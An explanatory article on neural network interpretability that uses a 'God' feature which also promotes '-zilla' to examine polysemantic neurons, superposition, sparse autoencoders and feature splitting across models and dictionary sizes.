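A researcher who looked at neuron A alone would find it most active on God, and weakly active on tax law and guitar chords. Silencing it would remove God completely, but it would also change Korean verbs from [−0.81, 0.59] to [0, 0.59], and the network would then identify them mainly as tax law, at 0.25. A researcher who checked only the effect on God might conclude that A is the God neuron. Any attempt to remove "god" therefore also disrupts unrelated concepts that share its neurons, in ways that the concepts' meanings would not suggest.

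The toy model also suggests which concepts are likely to share neurons. Elhage and colleagues found that features that often occur together tend to be placed at right angles, so that they don't interfere. If there is too little room for that, they are placed side by side, and with still less room they are merged into one. Features that never occur together tend to end up in opposite directions. God and Jesus should therefore have well-separated directions, while God could safely overlap with jellyfish. A feature that occurs more often than the others also ends up farther from them. God is therefore a better candidate for its own neuron than Godzilla, which is mentioned less often in written English.

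The two numbers in the pentagon aren't neurons in the full sense, because nothing ties the concepts to the axes. Rotating the whole pentagon wouldn't change what the network does. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another version with a ReLU on the compressed list too, as in an MLP block. In that version, many features lined up with single neurons. As features became rarer, neurons increasingly represented several features each, and some networks contained both single-feature and multi-feature neurons.

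This proves that superposition can happen in a network and can be useful, but not that the cat and car neuron is an example of it. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron can respond to unrelated concepts even when the network has enough neurons for each concept to have its own. In the simplest case, the features don't line up with the neurons. For example, a network with two neurons could store God as [0.71, 0.71] and Korean verbs as [−0.71, 0.71]. These directions are at right angles, so measuring one never picks up the other, but the second neuron is active for both. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by the overlap between features' directions, not by what individual neurons respond to.

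The example requires activations that can go below zero. The activations of ReLU neurons can't, and two directions with no negative components are at right angles only if no neuron is active in both. Many recent language models use neurons whose activations can go negative, so the explanation could still apply to them. It is the most benign of the explanations because rotating the axes would recover every concept perfectly.

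A neuron might also do one step of a calculation whose intermediate results have no everyday name. Suppose a layer needs to multiply x, how religious a text is, by y, how old-fashioned it is. One way is to use the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

and build each square out of several neurons. A neuron that helps with the first square is active whenever x + y is large, so it responds to modern sermons and to Victorian railway timetables. It would look polysemantic, although the layer is handling only two quantities. A related possibility is that the neuron does follow a single concept, but one the researcher doesn't have. Someone who had never heard of entropy might find a unit that tracks it baffling, since it would respond both to heating a gas and to mixing two gases.

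All of this assumes that a concept is a direction and that a higher activation means more of it. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that. Researchers can change a model's behavior by adding a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activations. Hewitt trained a single steering vector that made a language model do four different tasks when added at four different strengths. In principle, a weak activation could therefore stand for God and a strong one for something unrelated. The experiment doesn't show that training produces such codes for ordinary concepts, because Hewitt searched for a vector with this property.

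Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues propose in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024) that some neurons become polysemantic by accident. Before training, a network's weights are random, so each neuron responds a little more to some features than to others. Training strengthens the responses that are already useful. If there is also pressure to use few neurons per feature, the neuron that initially responds slightly more to a feature than other neurons do ends up representing it alone. Sometimes the same neuron has the strongest initial response to two features, such as dogs and airplanes, and ends up representing both.

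The group's earlier report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, works out how often this should happen. With n features and m neurons, any two features have a 1/m chance of starting out with the same favorite neuron. In half of these cases their weights have opposite signs, so that one feature uses positive activations and the other negative ones, and the final ReLU keeps them apart. Nothing then pushes them off the shared neuron. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of shared neurons is roughly

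n²/2 × 1/m × 1/2 = n²/4m

For 256 features, the formula gives about 64 shared neurons in a network with 256 neurons, and still about 4 in a network with 4,096. Experimental results over this range fitted the formula fairly well. Adding neurons is therefore an inefficient way to prevent accidental sharing. Superposition becomes unnecessary once there are as many neurons as features, but accidental sharing disappears only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features. For 1,000 features, those thresholds are 1,000 neurons and about a million. As a remedy that needs fewer extra neurons, the report suggests copying the shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise and continuing training in the hope that each copy takes over one feature.

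A reader objected that the training data never contained two features at once, and predicted that the effect would shrink greatly, perhaps to nothing, if features sometimes appeared together. The reply was that most unrelated features very rarely appear together in practice. That is plausible for God and Korean verbs, though "very rarely" over trillions of words of training text may still be often enough for a model to learn to separate them. The experiment also used an explicit penalty on activations to concentrate each feature in a single neuron, and large models usually aren't trained with such a penalty.

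The remaining explanation, which applies only to language, is that a neuron may respond to a word's form whatever the word means. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared neuron activations in nine models across pairs of sentences. In every model, activations were more similar when the two sentences used the same word in different senses, such as "bank" for a lender and for a riverside, than when they used different words with the same sense. In Meta's Llama 2 70B, the average similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, on a scale where 1 means the activations point in the same direction.

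Word form probably accounts for only part of polysemanticity. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for neurons in GPT-2, they reclassified about 10% of those that had counted as polysemantic, a figure they consider conservative. Word form also had less influence in the model's later layers. They tested whole words, so their results don't directly cover fragments like the "God" in "Godzilla". But the results make it likely that some neurons that seem to respond to both a deity and a monster are responding only to the letters "God".

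Sometimes the unrelated things a neuron responds to are linked by the neuron's effect on the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is involved in two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the fourth Gospel, whose author is John. In both cases, the neuron makes the token "John" more likely. An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron didn't mention John. A neuron that promotes the token "God" could likewise be active in prayers and in articles about Japanese cinema, where "God" may be the first token of "Godzilla".

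### Cammarata's case against superposition

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its founding examples. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped discover some of them. Cammarata describes the essay as informal and a working hypothesis, but it makes the strong claim that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1.

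The first piece of evidence is a circuit, a group of neurons and the connections between them. In 2019 Olah and Cammarata found that a car feature in InceptionV1 seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons in the next layer. They interpreted this as superposition. In their view, the network stored the car feature in an unusual combination of dog neurons, which later neurons would detect to recover the car. In 2026 Cammarata reported that no later neuron detects the combination. The researchers had not shown or seen any other such circuit, and Cammarata knows of no other published example.

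This is a good objection, because superposition makes sense only if the network can recover the features it stores. In the pentagon, the car would be one of the five arrows, and the re-reading implies that the row of Wᵀ that should recover it is missing. But the objection removes only one example, and a network could contain others that nobody has traced.

A second, broader piece of evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. When researchers first studied the model, they could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep networks learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same. In the new version, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes the original problem to architectural faults that made the later layers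 "overflow", and to weak tools that made it look worse than it was.

If a shortage of neurons had caused polysemanticity, the polysemanticity should have persisted in the new architecture, since the number of neurons hadn't changed and the photographs presumably contained as many features as before. A defender of superposition could reply that the new architecture distributes the work better across layers, leaving the last one less to store. The word "overflow" also implies too little room. InceptionV1 is also a fairly easy case for interpretable neurons, because its last layer has 1,024 of them and it chooses among about 1,000 categories.

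Cammarata's experiments with model size partly answer this question. Versions of the model across a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly interpretable. Neurons in the small versions covered coarser concepts, such as many kinds of car, while the large versions had separate neurons for particular kinds. Lack of room did not cause unrelated things to share a neuron at any size.

These results fit the toy model better than the essay's argument might suggest. Elhage and colleagues also found that a network with too little room merges features that often occur together, and different kinds of car share many parts. But under the toy model, rare and unrelated features should overlap rather than merge, and Cammarata did not find that in InceptionV1.

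Judgments that a neuron is "easy to interpret" also call for some caution. Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns in the top sentences for most random directions in BERT, so a person who looks for a meaning will often find one. Lenient judging can't easily explain a rise from almost none to almost all, but the tools had improved along with the architecture and may explain some of the rise.

Cammarata explains neurons that still seem to mix unrelated things as the result of recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern, extends to a neighboring one, and then extends again from there. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". Later it also responded to "diy", and eventually to the full phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear side by side. Someone who saw only the trained neuron would think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated,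 because the connecting step, "diy", is easy to miss. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 in its original form and followed the least interpretable neurons, they had also extended to reasonable neighboring patterns.

This explanation can be made to fit almost any pair of things, because some chain of short steps connects almost any two. For example, "God" leads to "Godzilla", "Godzilla" to Tokyo, and Tokyo to Japanese verbs. The evidence for recursive generalization therefore has to come from training. Researchers can save copies of a network as it learns and check whether "diy" came between the other two.

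### How others have replied

The early replies concern language models more than InceptionV1. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, argues that neurons in language models are sparse and easy to describe. In response, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model needs for each token. They switched off all but the most active neurons in 23 open models, allowing each model's prediction error to rise by at most 2.9%. Google's smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest needed 21.5%, but the largest has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many in total.

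If a model needs many neurons to predict even one token, it is harder to understand by reading its neurons one by one. Such a model also seems unlikely to handle "God" with a single neuron. Needing many neurons isn't evidence of superposition, though, because a thousand active neurons could each have one clear meaning.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running total that carries information between layers, but not in MLP neurons. The stream has a greater need for compression. Linsefors argues that if the neurons also used overlapping directions, the interference would create too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably use more resources than the overlap saved. Linsefors also points out that a method for splitting a network's weights into parts found fewer active parts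 in the MLP blocks than there were neurons, whereas superposition requires more parts than neurons. If this is right, God and Korean verbs could overlap in the stream while separate neurons respond to them.

The most direct evidence on language models comes from Shone and Dunlap, who looked at what neurons add to the output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. The same neuron could still contribute the concept of God in one text and Korean verbs in another.

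### What each explanation predicts for God and Godzilla

The explanations differ most clearly when Godzilla is compared with something that has no connection to God at all, such as Korean verbs:

| Explanation | God and Godzilla share a neuron? | God and Korean verbs share a neuron? |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Possibly, if they rarely occur together | About as likely |
| Features not aligned with neurons | Possibly | About as likely |
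| A step in a calculation | If both contribute to the same result, such as a measure of power | Less likely |
| Accident of initialization | By chance, in some training runs | Equally likely |
| Shared word form | Yes, where the model reads "God" as a separate token | No |
| Recursive generalization | Likely, through the letters or the idea of a powerful being | Only through a chain of intermediate steps |

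A neuron that responds to both God and Godzilla is weak evidence for superposition, because the two have enough in common that other explanations could account for it. A neuron that responds to God and Korean verbs, but not to any concepts in between, would be much better evidence that unrelated concepts can share a neuron.

Retraining the model from different random weights would help show whether an overlap is accidental. If the overlap between God and Godzilla is accidental, it should usually disappear, and God should share a neuron with some other concept or with none. If the overlap comes from spelling, it should return every time. Superposition is harder to test this way because Elhage and colleagues found that the statistics of the data strongly influence which features overlap, so some of the same pairs could return. Training a larger model is a better test of superposition, since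 extra neurons should reduce the need for features to share them.

The token at which researchers record a neuron also matters. When the model processes "God" in "Godzilla", it hasn't yet read "zilla". If the earlier text is identical, every neuron has the same activation at "God" however the text continues, so all six explanations predict the same result. To distinguish them, researchers need to record the neurons at "zilla" or later, or at a "God" that follows a list of Japanese monster films. After that list, a neuron that only detects the letters should stay active, while a neuron for deities should become less active because "God" is now more likely to begin "Godzilla" than to refer to a deity.

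## The feature for "God" in a small language model

Alexander's God feature is number 2663 from the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues built. They trained the model on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. That is a lot of text for 512 neurons, but they thought long training might produce cleaner features. They found the features by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the first.

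### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Here the input x is the list of 512 neuron activations at one token. The autoencoder turns x into a list of feature activations, f, and then uses f to build x′, a copy of x:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x′ = W_d f + b_d

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts b_d, a list that starts as a typical set of activations and is then adjusted by training. Each row of the matrix W_e contains one feature's weights for the 512 neurons. These weights give a score, as the "cat direction" did. The constants in b_e and the ReLU together set how high the score must be for the feature to be active.

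The second line is the decoder. It rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of feature directions (the columns of W_d) and adds b_d back.

Training adjusts both matrices and both lists of constants to reduce the following loss, averaged over tokens:

L = ‖x − x′‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second is a penalty on the total activation of the features, with strength λ. The pentagon of five concepts in two neurons shows why the penalty matters. God with an activation of 1 gives the neuron activations [1, 0], but so do tax law and guitar chords together, at 1.62 each. Both copies have zero squared error, but the penalty is λ for God alone and 3.24λ for the pair, so training favors God alone.

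The penalty also makes activations slightly too small. If λ is 0.1, the loss in this example is lowest when God has an activation of 0.95 instead of 1, because the smaller penalty outweighs the slightly worse copy. Bricken and colleagues also fix the length of every direction at 1. Otherwise, the autoencoder could reduce the penalty to almost nothing by making the directions very long and the activations very small.

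Bricken and colleagues chose the number of features in advance. They tried dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features and studied one with 4,096 most closely. That dictionary's autoencoder has about 4.2 million weights, compared with about 131,000 in the MLP block it describes. Some of its features were unusable, since 168 were never active in a sample of 100 million tokens and another 292 were active on less than one token in a million.

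The autoencoder's loss has no term for meaning or for the tokens that the language model goes on to predict. Because the autoencoder was not trained to give features sensible effects on those predictions, Bricken and colleagues treat such effects as a check on the method.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, reproduced the core results on a different one-layer model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models.

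### Feature 2663

According to Astral Codex Ten, the text that most activates feature 2663 is a line from the ancient historian Josephus: "And he passed on to Sepphoris, as God sent a snow". The other top examples also use the word "God".

Neurons 407, 182 and 259 contribute most to the feature, and none looks religious by itself. According to an automated summary, neuron 407 is active mainly on non-English text, especially accented Latin letters, and occasionally on HTML tags. Alexander suspected that the summary was more or less random, since single neurons in this model are so hard to interpret.

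The summary may still be right. Bricken and colleagues looked for the neuron whose activity best matched a feature for Arabic script, and found one that responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is only a small part. Under superposition, a neuron can contribute to the features for both God and accented letters, as long as other neurons distinguish the two.

Feature 2663 probably involves more than three neurons. In the direction for Arabic script, 27 neurons have an absolute weight of at least 0.1, and the three weights largest in magnitude are negative. In Nanda's model, about 92% of features were spread over many neurons, and a single neuron could account for only 4% of features.

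Alexander found only "-zilla" odd among the four continuations that feature 2663 makes more likely, but the other three ("bless", "forbid" and "damn") complete stock phrases. Predicting the four tokens requires no theology, since a simple table of the tokens that follow "God" in English would include them all. The label "the token 'God'" fits both the feature's inputs and its effects, while the label "God, creator of the universe" would make "-zilla" a mistake.

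The strongest examples fit either label, and only cases such as "Allah" could show which one is correct. A feature for the token "God" should probably stay inactive even on "guitar god", since tokenizers generally treat "God" and "god" as different tokens.

### What activates a feature and what it predicts

The encoder determines which inputs activate a feature. The feature's effect on the model depends on its direction in the decoder and on the model's output weights. Bricken and colleagues calculate this effect by first multiplying the direction by the output weights of the MLP block, which gives the 128 numbers that the feature adds to the residual stream. They then multiply these by the weights that convert the stream into token scores. The result is one number for each token in the vocabulary, shifted so that the median is zero. A positive number means the feature makes the token more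 likely.

A feature's inputs and effects can look quite different, which doesn't necessarily indicate an error. One feature is most active on "the" in mathematical text and promotes words such as "denominator". People would call it a feature for "the" if they saw only its inputs, or for mathematical nouns if they saw only its effects. Bricken and colleagues found that they could describe every feature in the one-layer model in both ways. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports that descriptions based on the inputs that most strongly activate a feature are generally worse at capturing its effect on what a model writes.

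The calculated scores are also an imperfect guide to a feature's effects. A feature might promote a token only in contexts where other features make that token nearly impossible. For example, feature 2663 could raise the score of "zilla" in every psalm while a feature for biblical prose lowers it by more. The lists of promoted tokens contain noise. One feature is active on the abbreviation "pone" in citations of the journal PLOS ONE and promotes the period that comes next. Its effects on all other tokens are small and seem to be interference from the features that share its neurons.

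Interventions are more reliable. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature to zero, the model's predictions of Arabic characters got worse. When they held features at a high value, the model wrote text that matched the features' descriptions. The four tokens that feature 2663 promotes are good evidence of a tendency, but they don't show how often the feature changes the model's predictions in a real psalm.

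The scores are harder to interpret in models with many layers. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogs the features of many models, lists a feature in an early layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B that promotes "God", "god", "Dios" and "Dieu". The calculation skips all the later layers that would normally use the feature, so the list mostly shows which words the feature's direction resembles. The words can't be predictions of the next token, since "God God" and "God Dios" are rare in any text.

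### Did the model lack room for Godzilla?

The language model has a fixed number of neurons, but the researchers choose how many features the autoencoder learns from them. Alexander thought that the model kept God and Godzilla together because it had too few neurons, and therefore too few features. However, feature 2663 must come from a dictionary with more than 2,600 features, over five times the number of neurons. The autoencoder could have used one of them for the "God" in "Godzilla" if the neurons' activations there were different enough from their activations for the word "God".

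A shortage of neurons can lead a model to use one neuron for several situations, as Bricken and colleagues show with a simple example. Suppose a text is in one of four equally common situations, A, B, C or D, and each is followed by a different token. The model has one neuron, which can only be on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model can predict A's token with certainty, but in the other three situations it can only give each of the three remaining tokens a probability of ⅓. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model can always narrow the next token to two equally likely options, and its average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Covering two situations with the neuron gives a lower loss, so training would favor it.

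At the token "God", the model has to predict the next token before the input includes the rest of the word, which could be "God" or "Godzilla". A second neuron therefore wouldn't solve the problem the way it would for A and B.

This depends on how the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, treats the name "Godzilla". Many tokenizers start from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merge the most frequent adjacent pair until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common words such as "God" become single tokens, while rarer ones stay split into several. The list for feature 2663 includes "-zilla" as a possible next token, so the small model's tokenizer must split "Godzilla" after "God" in at least some cases. If the whole name were always a single token, "zilla" would never follow "God" in training, and the model would not have learned to predict it.

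A tokenizer may split "Godzilla" differently depending on capital letters and spaces, because "Godzilla", "godzilla" and "GODZILLA" are different strings. Other words also split after "God". In Neuronpedia's entry for a God feature in Pythia-70M, a small open model trained on the Pile, the promoted tokens include "zilla" as well as "frey", "dess", "father", "speed" and "send", which complete Godfrey, goddess, godfather, Godspeed and godsend.

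Adding neurons wouldn't help the model identify which of these words "God" belongs to, because the model's activations at that token depend only on the token and the text before it. The earlier text would have to contain a clue, such as a mention of Tokyo or a monster.

Suppose the token "God" occurs 1,000 times in a collection of texts, with these invented counts:

| Earlier text | Occurrences of "God" | Followed by "zilla" | Best probability for "zilla" |
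|---|---|---|---|
| About monster films | 50 | 19 | 38% |
| About anything else | 950 | 1 | 0.1% |
| All texts together | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

A model that ignores the earlier text does best if it always gives "zilla" a probability of 2%. Its average loss when predicting whether "zilla" comes next is then about 0.098. If it treated Godzilla as irrelevant to God and gave "zilla" a probability of one in 10,000, the loss would rise to about 0.184. Training therefore favors raising the probability of "zilla". A model that also uses the earlier text can reduce the loss to about 0.041.

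Even then, the God feature doesn't have to split. In a one-layer model, the effects of different features on a token's score simply add up, apart from a rescaling step. The God feature can therefore contribute the same amount to "zilla" everywhere, as long as other features correct for the context. In the example, a feature for monster films would have to add about 3.4 to the score of "zilla" to raise its probability from 2% to 38%, and a feature for other kinds of text would have to subtract about 3.0. The model would then separate God from Godzilla very well, even though the God feature would still have "zilla" on its list.

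Bricken and colleagues doubt that models rely entirely on such sums. If a model represented "the" and physics separately, it could only add its prediction of the words that often follow "the" to its prediction of the words that are common in physics. A feature for "the" in physics can predict the next word more precisely. One of their larger dictionaries contains over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. There could also be a feature for "God" in texts about monsters. Alexander's prediction that the God feature would split in a larger dictionary could therefore be right even if the small model did not lack room.

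It is also unclear why the MLP block would need a feature for a single token. The model can learn which tokens usually follow "God" without the block, because the token's own vector passes through the residual stream straight to the output. Bricken and colleagues suspect that features of this kind are really several context-specific features that a small dictionary has combined. If so, they were combined because the dictionary had too little room, not because the language model did.

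Larger models offer a rough test. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each. In a dictionary of 24,576 features for its fifth layer, Neuronpedia lists a God feature that promotes "zilla" with a score of 1.01, close to the scores for "forbid" (1.02) and "Almighty" (0.98). The highest score, 1.29, belongs to "frey". The same dictionary has a separate religious feature, for which Neuronpedia lists "Almighty", "holiest", "angels", "Apostle" and "Buddha" but not "zilla". GPT-2 therefore had room for a religious feature without Godzilla, but its God feature still promotes "zilla". Neuronpedia also lists a feature close to the model's output that promotes "zilla" with a score of 1.08.

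A much smaller dictionary for GPT-2, with 3,072 features, has a broad God feature that fits poorly with Alexander's explanation. Neuronpedia lists "Almighty" and "Himself" near the top of its tokens, and "zilla" is not in the first ten. If God and Godzilla shared a feature because there were too few features, "zilla" should be more prominent in the smaller dictionary. The broad feature is active on 0.67% of tokens, about 23 times as many as the God feature in the fifth layer. The small dictionary describes a different layer, which could account for some of the difference.

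Neuronpedia has a feature labeled "references to God or divine themes" for Llama 3.1 8B, a far larger model. It promotes "frey", "send", "father" and "mother", so it too favors the endings of words that begin with "god". "Zilla" isn't in the top ten, perhaps because this model uses context better or its tokenizer divides the name differently. None of these comparisons exactly repeats the 2023 experiment, because the GPT-2 and Pythia features describe the residual stream instead of MLP neurons. But they make it unlikely that a shortage of neurons explains "-zilla".

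The ambiguity lasts only until the next token, "zilla", where attention can bring in the earlier "God" and the model can treat the two as one name. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes how deeper models combine the pieces of a word at its last token and retrieve a representation of the whole, a process that *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) calls detokenization. Researchers testing whether a model distinguishes the monster from the deity should therefore look at the representation at "zilla".

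### How well people could interpret the features

Feature 2663 is easy to understand, and Alexander could have picked it for that reason. To see whether it was typical, Bricken and colleagues had a co-author, Adam Jermyn, rate features and neurons without being told which was which. They divided each one's activations into evenly spaced intervals, from barely active to most active, and drew examples from across the range. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons.

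Jermyn gave each feature or neuron a score out of 14, with up to 3 points for confidence in an interpretation, 5 for how well the active tokens fitted it, 3 for how well the promoted tokens fitted it and 3 for how specific it was. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn couldn't guess what a neuron was for.

The gap is too large for small differences in judgment to explain, but all the ratings came from one person, who had worked on the project. The blinding may also have been imperfect. On random text, the average feature was inactive 88% of the time and the average neuron only 54%, so the rater could often have guessed whether they were scoring a feature or a neuron. The interpretations fitted weak activations less well than strong ones, and Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the weak activations may hide some polysemanticity.

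A high score also wouldn't show whether "God in religion" or "the token 'God'" is the right interpretation of feature 2663. Both are confident and specific, and they differ mainly in how well they fit the tokens the feature promotes. That fit is worth 3 of the 14 points, and "-zilla" is only one of those tokens.

A control experiment shows that we learn little from finding a feature that is active on one word. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their language model, which destroyed everything it had learned, and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model. Many of the new features were active on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Claude wrote descriptions of features from both models and then used the descriptions to predict activations. The median score was higher for the shuffled model's features than for the real model's, because a description like "active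 on the word 'file'" is easy to apply.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated this comparison in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Automated interpretability scores were often similar for trained and random networks, especially in the larger models. Even a random network passes on some information about which token it received, so an autoencoder could probably find a feature for "God" in a network that had learned nothing about English or religion.

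The promoted tokens are better evidence of learning. Claude read a feature's description and judged whether the feature promotes particular tokens. It was right 74% of the time for features, 58% for neurons, and no more often than chance (50%) for the shuffled model. "Bless", "forbid", "damn" and "-zilla" therefore show that the small model had learned something about "God", even if only which tokens tend to follow it.

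The features also leave part of the layer unexplained. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the neuron activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP block provides. They consider this an overestimate because the baseline, a model with no working MLP block, is especially poor.

### Whether another model has the same feature

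Alexander asked whether two models would have the same features, or whether one might have a single feature for God and Godzilla while the other had separate ones. Bricken and colleagues had trained a second transformer with the same design and data but different random starting weights, and they trained an autoencoder on each transformer. For every feature from the first autoencoder, they looked for the feature from the second whose activations were most strongly correlated with it over about 41 million tokens. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the best-matching neurons.

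Suppose two features are either on or off, and each is on for 1,000 tokens out of many millions. If their correlation is 0.72, they share about 720 of those tokens. That is far more than chance would produce, but each feature is still on for about 280 tokens where the other is off.

It also doesn't resolve Alexander's question about Godzilla. Suppose one model's God feature is on for 1,000 uses of "God", 50 of which begin "Godzilla", and the other model's feature is on only for the remaining 950. Their correlation would be about 0.97, well above the median, even though only the first is on for "Godzilla". A researcher would have to compare the two features on those 50 tokens to find this difference.

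Similar activations don't guarantee similar effects either. The Arabic features in the two models have a correlation of 0.91 in their activations but only 0.23 in their effects on token scores. For the PLOS ONE features, the correlations are 0.98 and less than zero. Bricken and colleagues attribute most of this mismatch to tiny, irrelevant effects on tokens that were unlikely to come next. When they counted only the effect on the token that actually came next, features with similar activations mostly had similar effects too.

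Later work found less agreement, even between autoencoders trained on the same language model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the autoencoder's random starting weights. When autoencoders with about 131,000 features were trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features in one run had a close match in the other. Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, so a single run probably misses some meaningful ones. The type of autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues used, with a ReLU and a penalty on total activation, was more consistent than the newer type in most of these tests, and smaller dictionaries were more consistent than larger ones.

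*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) used a stricter definition of a match and found that the overlap between runs increased with training, reaching about 20% after 200 million activations. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations. These percentages are shares of features, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.72, which is a correlation between activations.

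Some features also reappear across training runs much more reliably than others. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature from one run reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%, but many features reappeared nearly every time and a smaller group almost never did. The stable features included ones for single words, groups of synonyms and broader concepts. The unstable ones more often responded to punctuation or word fragments, and removing them made little difference to GPT-2's predictions. A feature for the whole word "God" is therefore more likely to reappear in another run than a feature for a fragment such as "zilla".

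## How one feature becomes several as the dictionary grows

Two dictionaries for the same model can differ because of their size as well as their random starting weights. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features on activations from the same model. One broad feature in a small dictionary often became several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. They called this feature splitting.

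The main example is the word "the" in mathematical text. The 512-feature dictionary has one general feature for it, which promotes words such as "denominator". The 16,384-feature dictionary has several narrower ones. One is active on "the" in texts about machine learning and promotes "dataset" and "classifier". Another, for abstract algebra and topology, promotes "quotient" and "subgroup", and a third, for gravitation and field theory, promotes "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". The narrower features respond to more specific texts and also promote more specific words.

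Bricken and colleagues traced features from one dictionary to the next by comparing them in pairs. They measured how similar two features' activations were on the tokens where one of them was active, and linked the pair if the similarity exceeded about 0.4. Features sometimes merge as well as split, so the links don't form a tree.

Some splits are hard to foresee. The smallest dictionary has one feature for base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. The 4,096-feature dictionary has three. One is active mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded some of the strings it was active on and found ordinary text, a distinction they hadn't expected the model to make. A God feature could likewise split in a way nobody has thought of, rather than by religion.

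Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an autoencoder with no limit on its size would find an idealized set of "true features". A small dictionary would then be a less detailed summary of those features. If the conjecture is right, there is a correct number of features for "god", and researchers could count them with a large enough dictionary.

### Looking for the split in God

Alexander's prediction in Astral Codex Ten that God would split, first from monster names and then by religion, follows the pattern of "the". A fair test needs dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer of the same model. Neuronpedia has such a series for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. These are some of the religious features in it:

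| Features in the dictionary | What the feature covers |
|---|---|
| 768 | Religious terms and concepts |
| 3,072 | Religious references and mentions of God; promotes "frey", "Almighty", "father" and "Himself" |
| 24,576 | Mentions of God; promotes "zilla", "father", "speed", "forbid" and "bless" |
| 24,576 | Worship; promotes "Almighty", "holiest", "worshipped" and "Savior" |
| 24,576 | Religious figures and quotations about faith |
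| 49,152 | Religion in general |
| 49,152 | Christian denominations |

In the 3,072-feature dictionary, the God feature promotes both religious words and the endings of names that start with "God". Neuronpedia lists scores of 1.39 for "frey" (as in "Godfrey"), 1.23 for "Almighty" and 1.21 for "father". The dictionary eight times as large has a separate feature that promotes the vocabulary of worship, and the top ten tokens Neuronpedia shows for that feature include no endings of "God" names.

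The split seems to be between the word "God", with everything that can follow it, and religion as a topic. Alexander expected a different split. The feature that Neuronpedia labels "mentions of God" promotes "zilla" as well as "forbid" and "bless", so it still covers both the deity and the monster. Neuronpedia's Christian denominations feature is closer to the Christian God feature he predicted, but it represents groups such as Baptists and Methodists rather than God. A feature for God in monster names could also exist among the other 49,000 features.

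A larger dictionary doesn't guarantee the split either. For the same layer of GPT-2, Neuronpedia lists a feature from a different dictionary, also with 24,576 features, that again promotes both theological words ("Himself" at 1.44, "Almighty" at 1.25 and "Creator" at 0.93) and a name ending ("frey" at 0.90).

Comparisons with larger models are looser because their layers and tokenizers differ. In a dictionary of 131,072 features for Llama 3.1 8B, Neuronpedia lists one labeled "God". It promotes "God", "god" and "GOD" and, a little less, the Chinese character for "heaven". Its top ten tokens also include the Japanese syllable "go", which begins both Gojira and the Japanese transcription of the English word "God". All of these scores are low, so the last tokens may be noise.

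Neuronpedia lists a feature in Gemma 2 27B labeled "names containing God". It most strongly promotes "forbid", "awful", "knows", "fearing", "help" and "willing", which complete phrases such as "God forbid" and "God-fearing", rather than the name endings one would expect from the label, such as "zilla" and "frey". Alexander's guess that a large model separates God from Godzilla may be correct here, although the label suggests otherwise.

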